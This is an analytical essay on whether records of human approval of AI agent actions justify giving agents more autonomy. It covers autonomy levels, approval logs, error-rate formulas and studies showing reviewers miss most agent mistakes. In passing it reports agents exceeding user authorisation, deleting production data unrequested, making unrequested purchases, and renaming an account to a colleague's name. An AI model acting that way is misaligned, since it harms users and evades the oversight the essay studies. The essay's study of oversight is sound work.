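# Human approval as evidence for giving AI agents more autonomy

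## What staged approval is and what it is supposed to show

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions towards a goal that a person has set. Under staged approval, a person must at first accept each consequential action before it takes effect. Once the log of those decisions looks good, the organisation lets the agent take some of the actions alone. Software companies and government agencies recommend versions of this practice. The intuitive reasoning is that if people have checked the agent's work many times and found little wrong with it, the work will stay good when the checking stops.

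Unlike simple chatbots, AI agents can act on outside systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model that does the reasoning, instructions that set its limits, and tools that connect it to systems such as a customer database, an email account or a payment service. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on its number of turns. Under OpenAI's definition, a simple chatbot is not an agent because the chatbot's language model does not control the course of the work.

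Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and produces a request to refund 40 dollars to the customer's card. The model doesn't move the money itself. Ordinary software passes its request to the payment service, and the shop can put an approval gate at that step. The software then shows the request to a reviewer and holds it until that person accepts, edits or rejects it.

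AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives engineers fairly detailed instructions for building such gates. The reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the likely impact and the history of the run so far. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The system logs every decision with the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time. Over weeks or months, these entries form the approval record.

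### The stages

An agent usually starts by suggesting. It drafts the refund and an employee makes it. Next, it acts after approval, as in the shop above. Then it acts under monitoring, paying the refund at once while somebody watches and can step in. Finally, it acts alone, and people look at its work afterwards or when a customer complains. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes similar levels. At the lowest level, a person directs and approves every step. At higher levels, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the highest level, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

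The organisation can sort the agent's actions into classes and decide how much approval each class needs, so that small refunds go through unattended while account deletions still need a person's approval. AWS proposes three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. Moving a class towards less approval is called promotion, and moving it back is called demotion.

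Engineers have graded automation like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. The numbered levels of driving automation are a similar scale. Several later frameworks for AI agents borrow their scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role. Its running example is an agent with a web browser, a code runner and a document editor, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

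| Level | User's role | How the research request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
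| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or an action that needs the user's sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The word "approver" can mislead, because at level 4 the user sees only the obstacles and the consequential actions, and the rest of the run proceeds without review. A person who must accept every action is near the bottom of the scale, close to the operator, whose agent may propose actions but cannot execute them without consent. So an organisation that starts by approving everything and ends by letting the agent act unattended has crossed most of the scale, which is a larger change than "removing the approval step" suggests.

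### Autonomy as a decision

Only the user's role changes across the five versions of the example, while the model, tools, computer and request stay the same. This illustrates Feng and colleagues' main point that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction to organisations, with levels that depend on how much accountability an organisation will accept for the agent. Much depends on whether somebody can undo the action. A coding agent's change to a source-code repository is easy to reverse, but a command to an industrial chemical process is not.

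Giving an AI agent more autonomy is a decision that somebody has to justify. A good test score does not settle it, because permission does not simply follow from capability. The approval record is the obvious evidence to cite.

Vendors do not always give customers a chance to build such a record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 prominent agents on the five-level scale, using public documentation and correspondence with developers but without testing the products. Many products span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval at sensitive moments such as a checkout. On business platforms, people configure the agent closely, at levels 1 and 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a database changes. The index found that deployed agents in six of the 30 products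 could run this way with nobody involved during the task. An organisation that goes straight from designing an agent to running it this way skips the approval stage, so it has no approval record by which to judge the agent.

### The case for starting with approval

Supporters of staged approval argue first that it prevents harm. New agents fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and an approval step lets people find those failures before the proposed actions are carried out. OpenAI calls human intervention especially important early in deployment, when it helps teams identify failures, uncover unusual cases and set up a cycle of evaluation. It says sensitive or irreversible actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds or making payments, should stay under human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's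 signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advised organisations in July to deploy agents progressively and extend their autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. On this view, operators relax the approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability.

The cost of review is another reason to give agents more autonomy. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. If a reviewer has to read every 40-dollar refund, the agent saves the shop little labour, so the shop will be under pressure to let the agent issue these refunds without approval, whether or not the evidence supports doing so.

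Official bodies that urge caution reach different conclusions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote jointly, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, even a perfect approval record would not justify giving agents high-stakes work.

The second argument for staged approval is that it evaluates an agent on real work rather than on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. For many jobs no suitable benchmark exists. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that run agents, 15 of which evaluate them without a benchmark. Regulated fields lack public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Other teams customise the agent so heavily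 for each client that no common test would fit. Coding is an exception, because a team can check a program by compiling it and running its tests. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals learns of mistakes much later, through financial losses or delays for patients. When there is no benchmark and results arrive late, an expert who approves or rejects today's case provides fast, inexpensive feedback.

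Pan and colleagues also give the best available picture of how much current practice relies on people. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed 306 practitioners, and they based their main analysis on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. They also report in their abstract that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation. "Primarily" slightly overstates the result, because the figure comes from 31 answers to a question that let respondents choose several methods. About 23 of those teams have people check the output, and 52% of the 31 use a second language model as a judge, mostly alongside human checks.

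The numbers are small, many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the results as fixed rates. Counting the steps an agent takes before a person gets involved also doesn't show what that person does, which could be anything from careful checking to typing the next request. In one case from the interviews, the agent recommends a fix for a live computer system and engineers decide whether to carry it out. It still seems solid enough that in 2025, teams with working agents gave them little autonomy and relied heavily on human judgement to find out whether they worked. Some teams may intend to continue this way indefinitely. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, in which case approval would be permanent rather than a stage before greater autonomy.

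The third argument is that the record kept during staged approval can help show whether an agent is ready for more autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific computing that still requires approval for some actions. The agent can read files and edit the user's own working directories without asking, but it needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job. Before the developers let it perform a class of actions unattended, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, they want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. They expect their logs of failures and feedback to provide that evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) goes further and makes both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation formal conditions for promotion to greater autonomy.

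### Two jobs for one gate

The gate is meant to stop bad actions in the first argument and to measure the agent in the third. A gate that stops bad actions well does not necessarily measure the agent well, but this is easy to miss because one click by one reviewer serves both purposes.

Suppose that after six months, hardly any wrong refunds from the refund agent have reached customers. The gate has succeeded as a safeguard, whether the agent rarely proposed wrong refunds or an attentive reviewer caught plenty of them. But the decision to promote the agent depends almost entirely on which of these happened, because after promotion the reviewer will no longer be there to catch its mistakes.

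Features that improve the safeguard can spoil the measurement. AWS recommends an automatic filter that removes policy violations before the reviewer sees them. This is sensible protection and saves the reviewer time, but the reviewer's decisions then cover only what the filter let through. The log that AWS specifies records a name, a rationale and a time for each decision. It serves compliance and audit, but does not record whether the approved refund later turned out to be right. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed separate safeguard from measurement more cleanly. A second model scores each response, and the team sends the low-confidence ones to experts as a safeguard. The team also checks a random sample of the high-confidence ones to measure how often the apparently safe cases are wrong.

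Feng and colleagues propose evaluating autonomy in the opposite order from staged approval. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks without help. If it misses the required success rate, the evaluators add a little human involvement, starting with approvals and rejections, and repeat until it passes. The first round measures unassisted performance directly. Staged approval starts with the most human involvement and then removes it, so the people running it see unassisted performance last, on live work. They accept that order because mistakes on real work have consequences, but it means they must infer how the agent will perform unassisted before they can observe it.

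Staged approval is meant to estimate the agent's unsupervised error rate, which is the share of its actions that would be wrong if no one reviewed them. If the agent proposes 1,000 refunds and 40 would go to the wrong person or be for the wrong amount, the rate is 4%, however many of those 40 the reviewer stops.

Even this definition assumes that someone can judge actions one at a time, which is harder in long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, and failed the task. A reviewer who had to approve account changes might well have stopped the renaming, but would have had nothing to approve or reject while the agent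 waited.

The definition works well enough for refunds and similar self-contained actions, and it gives the promotion decision a target, the agent's unsupervised error rate. The reviewer's approvals reflect the agent's performance, but how well they estimate that rate depends on how many mistakes the reviewer notices, which cases reach the gate, and whether the agent behaves the same way once the gate is gone.

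## What an approval record measures and what it leaves out

An approval record consists of reviewers' decisions, and an organisation that wants to know the agent's unsupervised error rate has to infer it from those decisions. How well it can do this depends on what happens between the agent's proposal and the log entry.

### From proposal to log entry

The shop handling the 40-dollar refund for the broken lamp could build its gate with software from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. The software first checks the agent's call to the refund tool against a policy the shop wrote. The policy can exempt some calls from review, such as refunds below 20 dollars. For any other refund, the reviewer sees the tool's name, the call's arguments (here the order number and the amount) and a short description. The reviewer can edit the arguments before the call runs, and can send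 the agent feedback when rejecting a call.

Redesigning the approval screen can change the rejection rate even when the agent stays the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged agents' requests with different amounts of supporting evidence. Showing participants the evidence accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. A summary of the action's effects was associated with a further drop, though with wide uncertainty, and participants who had the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

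For example, organisations that use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can export a log entry for each permission decision. The entry gives the tool's name, the time, the decision (accept or reject) and the source of the decision. If a settings rule lets a call through without a prompt, the entry still records an accept, with "config" as the source. The same is usually true of a call that matches a permission the user granted earlier in the session. If the user dismisses a prompt without answering, the entry records a reject. Anyone who divides accepts by total entries without checking the sources will count many actions that no person looked at.

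The entry includes the text of the command only if someone has turned on a setting for it. When a call runs, another entry records whether it succeeded, which means only that the tool ran without an error. In the shop example, a refund to the wrong customer would count as a success as long as the payment went through. Rejected calls produce no such entry because they never run.

None of the documented fields records the reviewer's reason or a later finding that the action was wrong, though AWS's recommended log does include a rationale. Evidence that the reviewer read the proposal is harder to find. Claude Code has an optional trace, still in beta, that measures how long a call waited for permission. This is weak evidence at best, because during a forty-second wait the reviewer could have been reading carefully or away from the screen.

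### What a rejection rate is made of

Even a complete log of accepts and rejects mixes the agent's performance with the reviewer's. Let *e* be the unsupervised error rate, *s* the detection rate (the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects) and *f* the false rejection rate (the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects). For now, count a corrective edit as a rejection. Wrong proposals make up a share *e* of the total, and the reviewer stops a share *s* of them. Correct proposals make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and the reviewer stops a share *f* of those. The overall rejection rate *r* is therefore

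*r* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Rearranging gives *r* = *f* + *e*(*s* − *f*), and so

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for language models that grade other models' output. In staged approval, the reviewer takes the place of the test. The log records only *r*, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

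Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts, which gives a realistic value for *r*. The table shows *e* for a reviewer who catches 90% of wrong proposals and for one who catches 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an Anthropic experiment.

| With a rejection rate of 3% | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
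|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised error rate if *f* = 0 | 3.3% | 22% |
| Unsupervised error rate if *f* = 2% | 1.1% | 8.6% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and do not estimate the error rate of Claude Code or any other product. The 3% comes from real users and the 13.6% from testers facing one kind of dangerous command, and reviewers are unlikely to catch every kind of mistake equally often. Still, the same 3% is consistent with an agent that is wrong about once in 90 proposals or one that is wrong more than once in five.

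Even a small false rejection rate matters when few proposals are rejected. If 30 proposals in 1,000 are rejected and *f* is 2%, most of the 30 were fine. The estimate of *e* is also much less reliable when the reviewer is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, here *s* − *f*, is small. Lowering *f* from 2% to 1% raises the estimate from 1.1% to 2.2% for the 90% reviewer, but from 8.6% to 15.9% for the 13.6% reviewer. If *s* equals *f*, the reviewer rejects good and bad proposals equally often, and the record can't be used to estimate *e*, however many decisions it contains.

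*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an automated gate reviewed an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed conversations only for crashes and breaches of a few hard rules, regardless of what an AI judge had noted about quality. With no flags, the formula has no signal to correct. The same is true of an approval log with no rejections if nobody knows how attentive the reviewer was. Zhang and colleagues also worked through an example in which a gate flags 10% of cases and catches roughly a fifth of the defects. The true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often the gate flags good cases, and they treat that range as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

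An organisation can estimate *s* by planting errors among the real proposals. Otherwise it has to assume a value, and that assumption can decide the result. *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a way to judge whether business agents are reliable enough to deploy, assumes in its main analysis that human review succeeds 90% of the time. Lowering that figure to 80%, with the same agent data, raised the average share of cases that had to go to a reviewer by 23 percentage points.

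### Errors that get past the reviewer

Customers of the shop experience a different error rate, the one among approved refunds. Out of all proposals, a share *e*(1 − *s*) is wrong and gets through, and the reviewer approves a share 1 − *r* in total. The error rate among approved actions is therefore

*e*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, the reviewer rejects 30, and *f* is zero. If the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, about 33 proposals were wrong and 3 of those got through, an error rate of 0.34% among the 970 approved refunds. If the shop removes this reviewer, the rate rises to 3.3%, nearly ten times as high. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, about 221 proposals were wrong and 191 got through, or 19.6% of the approved refunds. Because this reviewer catches so few mistakes, removing this reviewer raises the rate only to 22%.

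A manager who looks only at completed refunds will therefore see the best results where the reviewer is best at catching errors, which is also where promoting the agent would change the results most. Those results are the weakest evidence of how the agent would perform alone, unless someone also counts the rejections. The reviewer stopped 30 wrong refunds and missed 3, so the agent would have got 33 wrong by itself.

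### The selection argument

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, make a related objection to a promotion rule in their own software. The software holds an agent's command until a person approves or rejects it. It keeps a separate count for each combination of a resource, such as a code repository, and a class of action. An approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches a threshold, ten by default, the agent may perform that class of action on that resource without asking, unless that class always needs approval.

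Every action in such a run is one that a person let through. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, Taneja and Weber argue, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer and not about the agent. The run puts a limit on "the failure rate under review", while the operator needs the failure rate without review. They know of no way to close that gap from the ledger alone. (How many clean approvals would be enough is a separate problem, and more of them would not remove this one.)

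The rule is also more likely to grant autonomy when the reviewer is inattentive, because a reviewer who misses mistakes is more likely to approve ten proposals in a row. Suppose 20% of an agent's proposals are wrong, independently of one another, and the reviewer never rejects a correct one. A reviewer who catches every mistake would approve ten in a row only 11% of the time, compared with 76% for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them.

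The argument about the ledger seems right, and the formula for *e* supports it, because the agent's error rate cannot be calculated from the decisions alone, without *s* and *f*. But part of the difficulty comes from resetting the count. An agent that gets ten approvals straight away ends up with the same count as one that gets there after six rejections. An organisation that keeps a record of all the rejections has a value for *r*, and can use the formula once it has measured *s* and *f* for its reviewers.

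An organization can also check how approved actions turned out, but it can't check how refused actions would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which people see outcomes only for the cases that somebody let through. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from a company that made very small loans. Loan officers had decided on the applications, and the company had repayment data only for the loans they approved. If an officer had refused a loan that an AI system would have granted, the company couldn't see whether the borrower would have repaid. When the data come from a single human-run process, the uncertainty about the AI acting alone is proportional to the share of cases that the person refused and the AI would have carried out.

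This is fairly encouraging for an approval gate. The agent proposed 1,000 refunds and the reviewer rejected 30, so only those 30 remain in doubt once the shop has investigated the 970 approved refunds. If the shop finds that 3 of the 970 were wrong, the agent's unsupervised error rate on these cases lies between 0.3%, if all the rejections were mistaken, and 3.3%, if all were justified. If it finds that 191 were wrong, the rate lies between 19.1% and 22.1%. The approval log would look the same in both cases, but the shop can tell them apart by following up, without knowing how attentive its reviewer was.

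For refunds, a second person can narrow the range further by comparing the 30 rejected proposals with the orders. Nobody can do that for a loan that was never made. The calculation also assumes that the investigation finds the mistakes and that an action turns out the same way whoever decided on it. It covers only the proposals that reached the gate. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, so the remaining prompts are not a random sample of what the agent does.

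### What the rates and times can show

Organisations nevertheless have approval rates, edit rates and timings long before they have audited outcomes. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose using these measures to check whether review is real. They place an agent in the tier where a person approves every material action only if the log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit and sometimes reject. If reviewers accept reflexively, then whatever the software's settings require, the agent belongs in the next tier up, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues would also check whether the reviewer's screen named the resource that the action would affect.

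Review time is better evidence of poor review than of good review. A reviewer who approves a sixty-line database script in one second hasn't read it, but one who takes a minute may still miss the mistake. A short review can also be adequate, since an experienced employee may need only three seconds for a simple refund. Edits show that somebody engaged with the proposal, though a reviewer can improve the wording of an email and overlook the wrong account number in it.

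A very high approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic says that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but also that 97% approval suggests many users are clicking through by reflex. Both could be true, though Anthropic had a reason to stress the reflex because it was explaining why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently can say no. But users may reject a plan just because they want something else, so neither that 39% nor the 3% of permission prompts they don't approve is an error rate. A combined approval rate for plans and commands would also change whenever the mix did, which is a good reason to keep a separate rate for each class of action.

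A falling rejection rate can mean that the agent is improving or that its reviewer is catching fewer errors. *The Digital Apprentice*, an earlier paper by the pair who made the selection argument, includes a falling rate among its conditions for promotion. The share of outputs needing correction must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three evaluation windows before. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 5% while its reviewer tires and goes from catching 90% of errors to catching 30%. With no false rejections, the correction rate falls by two thirds, from 4.5% to 1.5%, even though the agent has not improved. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that a low correction rate can come from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and treats the reviewer's engagement as something to monitor.

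### Why the labels are noisy

The formula counts each proposal as either accepted or rejected, but reviewers also edit proposals. If the reviewer changes a refund from 400 dollars to 40, the agent made a mistake and the reviewer caught it, but if the reviewer changes "Hi" to "Dear" in the email, the proposal was probably fine. Counting every edit as a rejection therefore inflates *f*, while counting none of them hides mistakes that the agent would have made by itself. Some logs make edits easy to miss. In Anthropic's format, a call whose arguments were rewritten during the permission step can still appear as an accept, so an analyst would have to compare the proposed arguments with the executed ones to notice the change.

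An edit or rejection can also change what the agent does next. LangChain warns that significant changes to a tool call may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. If a reviewer rejects a refund with feedback, the agent may try again and get it right. The log then shows one rejection and one approval for a single refund, but without a reviewer the agent would have sent the wrong payment and never made the second proposal.

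Reviewers also disagree about what counts as wrong, or notice different things. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent, using shared written criteria. One flagged defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had caught a real defect that the other missed. As approvers, they would have rejected 19% and 11% of the same work, so a change of reviewer could look like a change in the agent. Both readers worked carefully from full transcripts, which is more than most people do at an approval prompt.

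Other mistakes come to light only later. The shop may discover that it refunded the wrong customer three weeks afterwards, when the right one complains. Unless somebody marks the old entry, it remains an approval in the log. Even if the shop always does this, last week's refunds will seem to contain fewer mistakes than last quarter's, because there has been less time to discover them. A decision to promote the agent based mainly on its most recent results therefore relies on the least complete entries.

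## How well people detect an agent's mistakes

An approval record can't show what share of an agent's mistakes a reviewer catches, so that rate has to be measured in tests with known mistakes. These tests have mostly found rates far below the 90% that *READY or Not* assumes.

### Anthropic's experiment

The 13.6% in the earlier examples comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check called auto mode would become the default on several Claude Code plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed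 text had changed.

The testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each proposed action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. About one command in ten got past both. Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

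The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That 5% is not much higher than the 3% of all permission prompts that real users of Claude Code reject, so a log of the testers' decisions late in a session may carry almost no information about the agent. The comparison is rough because it is between testers and ordinary users, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

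With a sample of 1,053, the main result has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether these testers resemble the reviewers at any particular company. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, so a developer with a live customer database may well have looked harder. But people are usually more careful when they know that someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes look ordinary. These differences have opposite effects on the detection rate, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

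Each tester received only one planted command, so the experiment gives a rate for the group, not for individuals. The drop from 17% to 5% compares testers who received the command early with different testers who received it late. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would have included more of them, which could explain part of the drop.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it built the classifier to stop dangerous commands. The classifier's advantage is less clear in subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The same post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production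 infrastructure themselves. The experiment is good evidence against trusting someone who clicks through dozens of command prompts, but much weaker evidence about careful review.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

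These sessions were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode, and people may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Both percentages also depend on what the pipeline flags. If it flags more borderline sessions in auto mode, that alone would make the 2.4% look low. The comparison does show that serious harm occurred in real sessions with manual approval, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because it leaves out the harmful proposals that people stopped.

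### When mistakes are common

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that exceeded the agent's proper scope, so a single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of mistake. Reviewers also do better when they meet mistakes often.

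The game's players caught two thirds of threats, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, but the players had more reason to expect them. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, and the game warned players about them and deducted points for approving one. A reviewer at work gets no such warning and may go days without seeing a dangerous proposal. Some players also did well by refusing nearly everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt they saw.

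In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action stopped about 60% of these overreaching actions (142 of 238) and 6% of the actions that the task required.

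Some of these 96 approvals may not have been errors. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce the trip publicly. Yan counts both as overreach because the user had requested neither. An organisation that measures its own reviewers also has to decide what counts as a mistake, because the detection rate will depend on that definition.

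*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which unpaid volunteers judged requests in invented cases. Those who saw only an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of the requests that broke the user's instructions, even though half of all requests were violations.

### Confident reviewers who miss defects

Someone who reviews finished work has more time and more ways to check than someone who faces a command prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the built-in checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. For example, the code for a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned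 participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). They noticed it in 32 (45%), which is all an approver would have had to do. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have helped very little.

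In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. An approval log that counted tests run or questions asked would have recorded many of the failed reviews as active.

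Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. The share of participants who fixed a given defect ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose. Their short exercises also differ greatly from work in a large commercial codebase.

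### Professionals reviewing AI output

Professional expertise does not guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* adds that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. According to Epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study was a simulation with no real patients at risk, but the messages were of a kind the physicians answer every week.

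*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

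The opening run of ten correct suggestions resembles the early weeks of staged approval, when the reviewer comes to trust an agent because its proposals are good. An organisation might see those proposals as evidence about the agent, but they may also be changing how the reviewer judges its work.

### Why people miss mistakes

The radiologists' results fit the pattern of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Aviation researchers first described it in crews who relied on automated aids. In a 2010 review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and a developer who gets a permission prompt while writing something else is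 in that position.

How often mistakes occur probably matters too. The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Reviewers and what they judged | Share of items with a mistake | Share of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, agent commands | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Physicians, drafted replies | 22% | At most 35% for any one error |
| Radiologists, suggested ratings | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
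| Programmers, silent defects | 33%, and as many visible failures | 39% fixed |
| Game players, agent commands | About 34% | About 66% |
| Non-developers, assistant's actions | 39% | About 60% |
| Volunteers, requests with an ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |

The lowest detection rate comes from the experiment in which mistakes were rarest, but physicians and radiologists encountered mistakes fairly often and still missed most of them. None of these experiments varied only the frequency of mistakes, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in detection rates is due to rarity.

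Reviewers can be expected to check somewhat less carefully when mistakes are rare. If one proposal in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who catches every mistake spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each one found. Few people keep that up when the other 199 checks find nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one regular AI user described checking at first, then handing over once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

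Their experiment also offers weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

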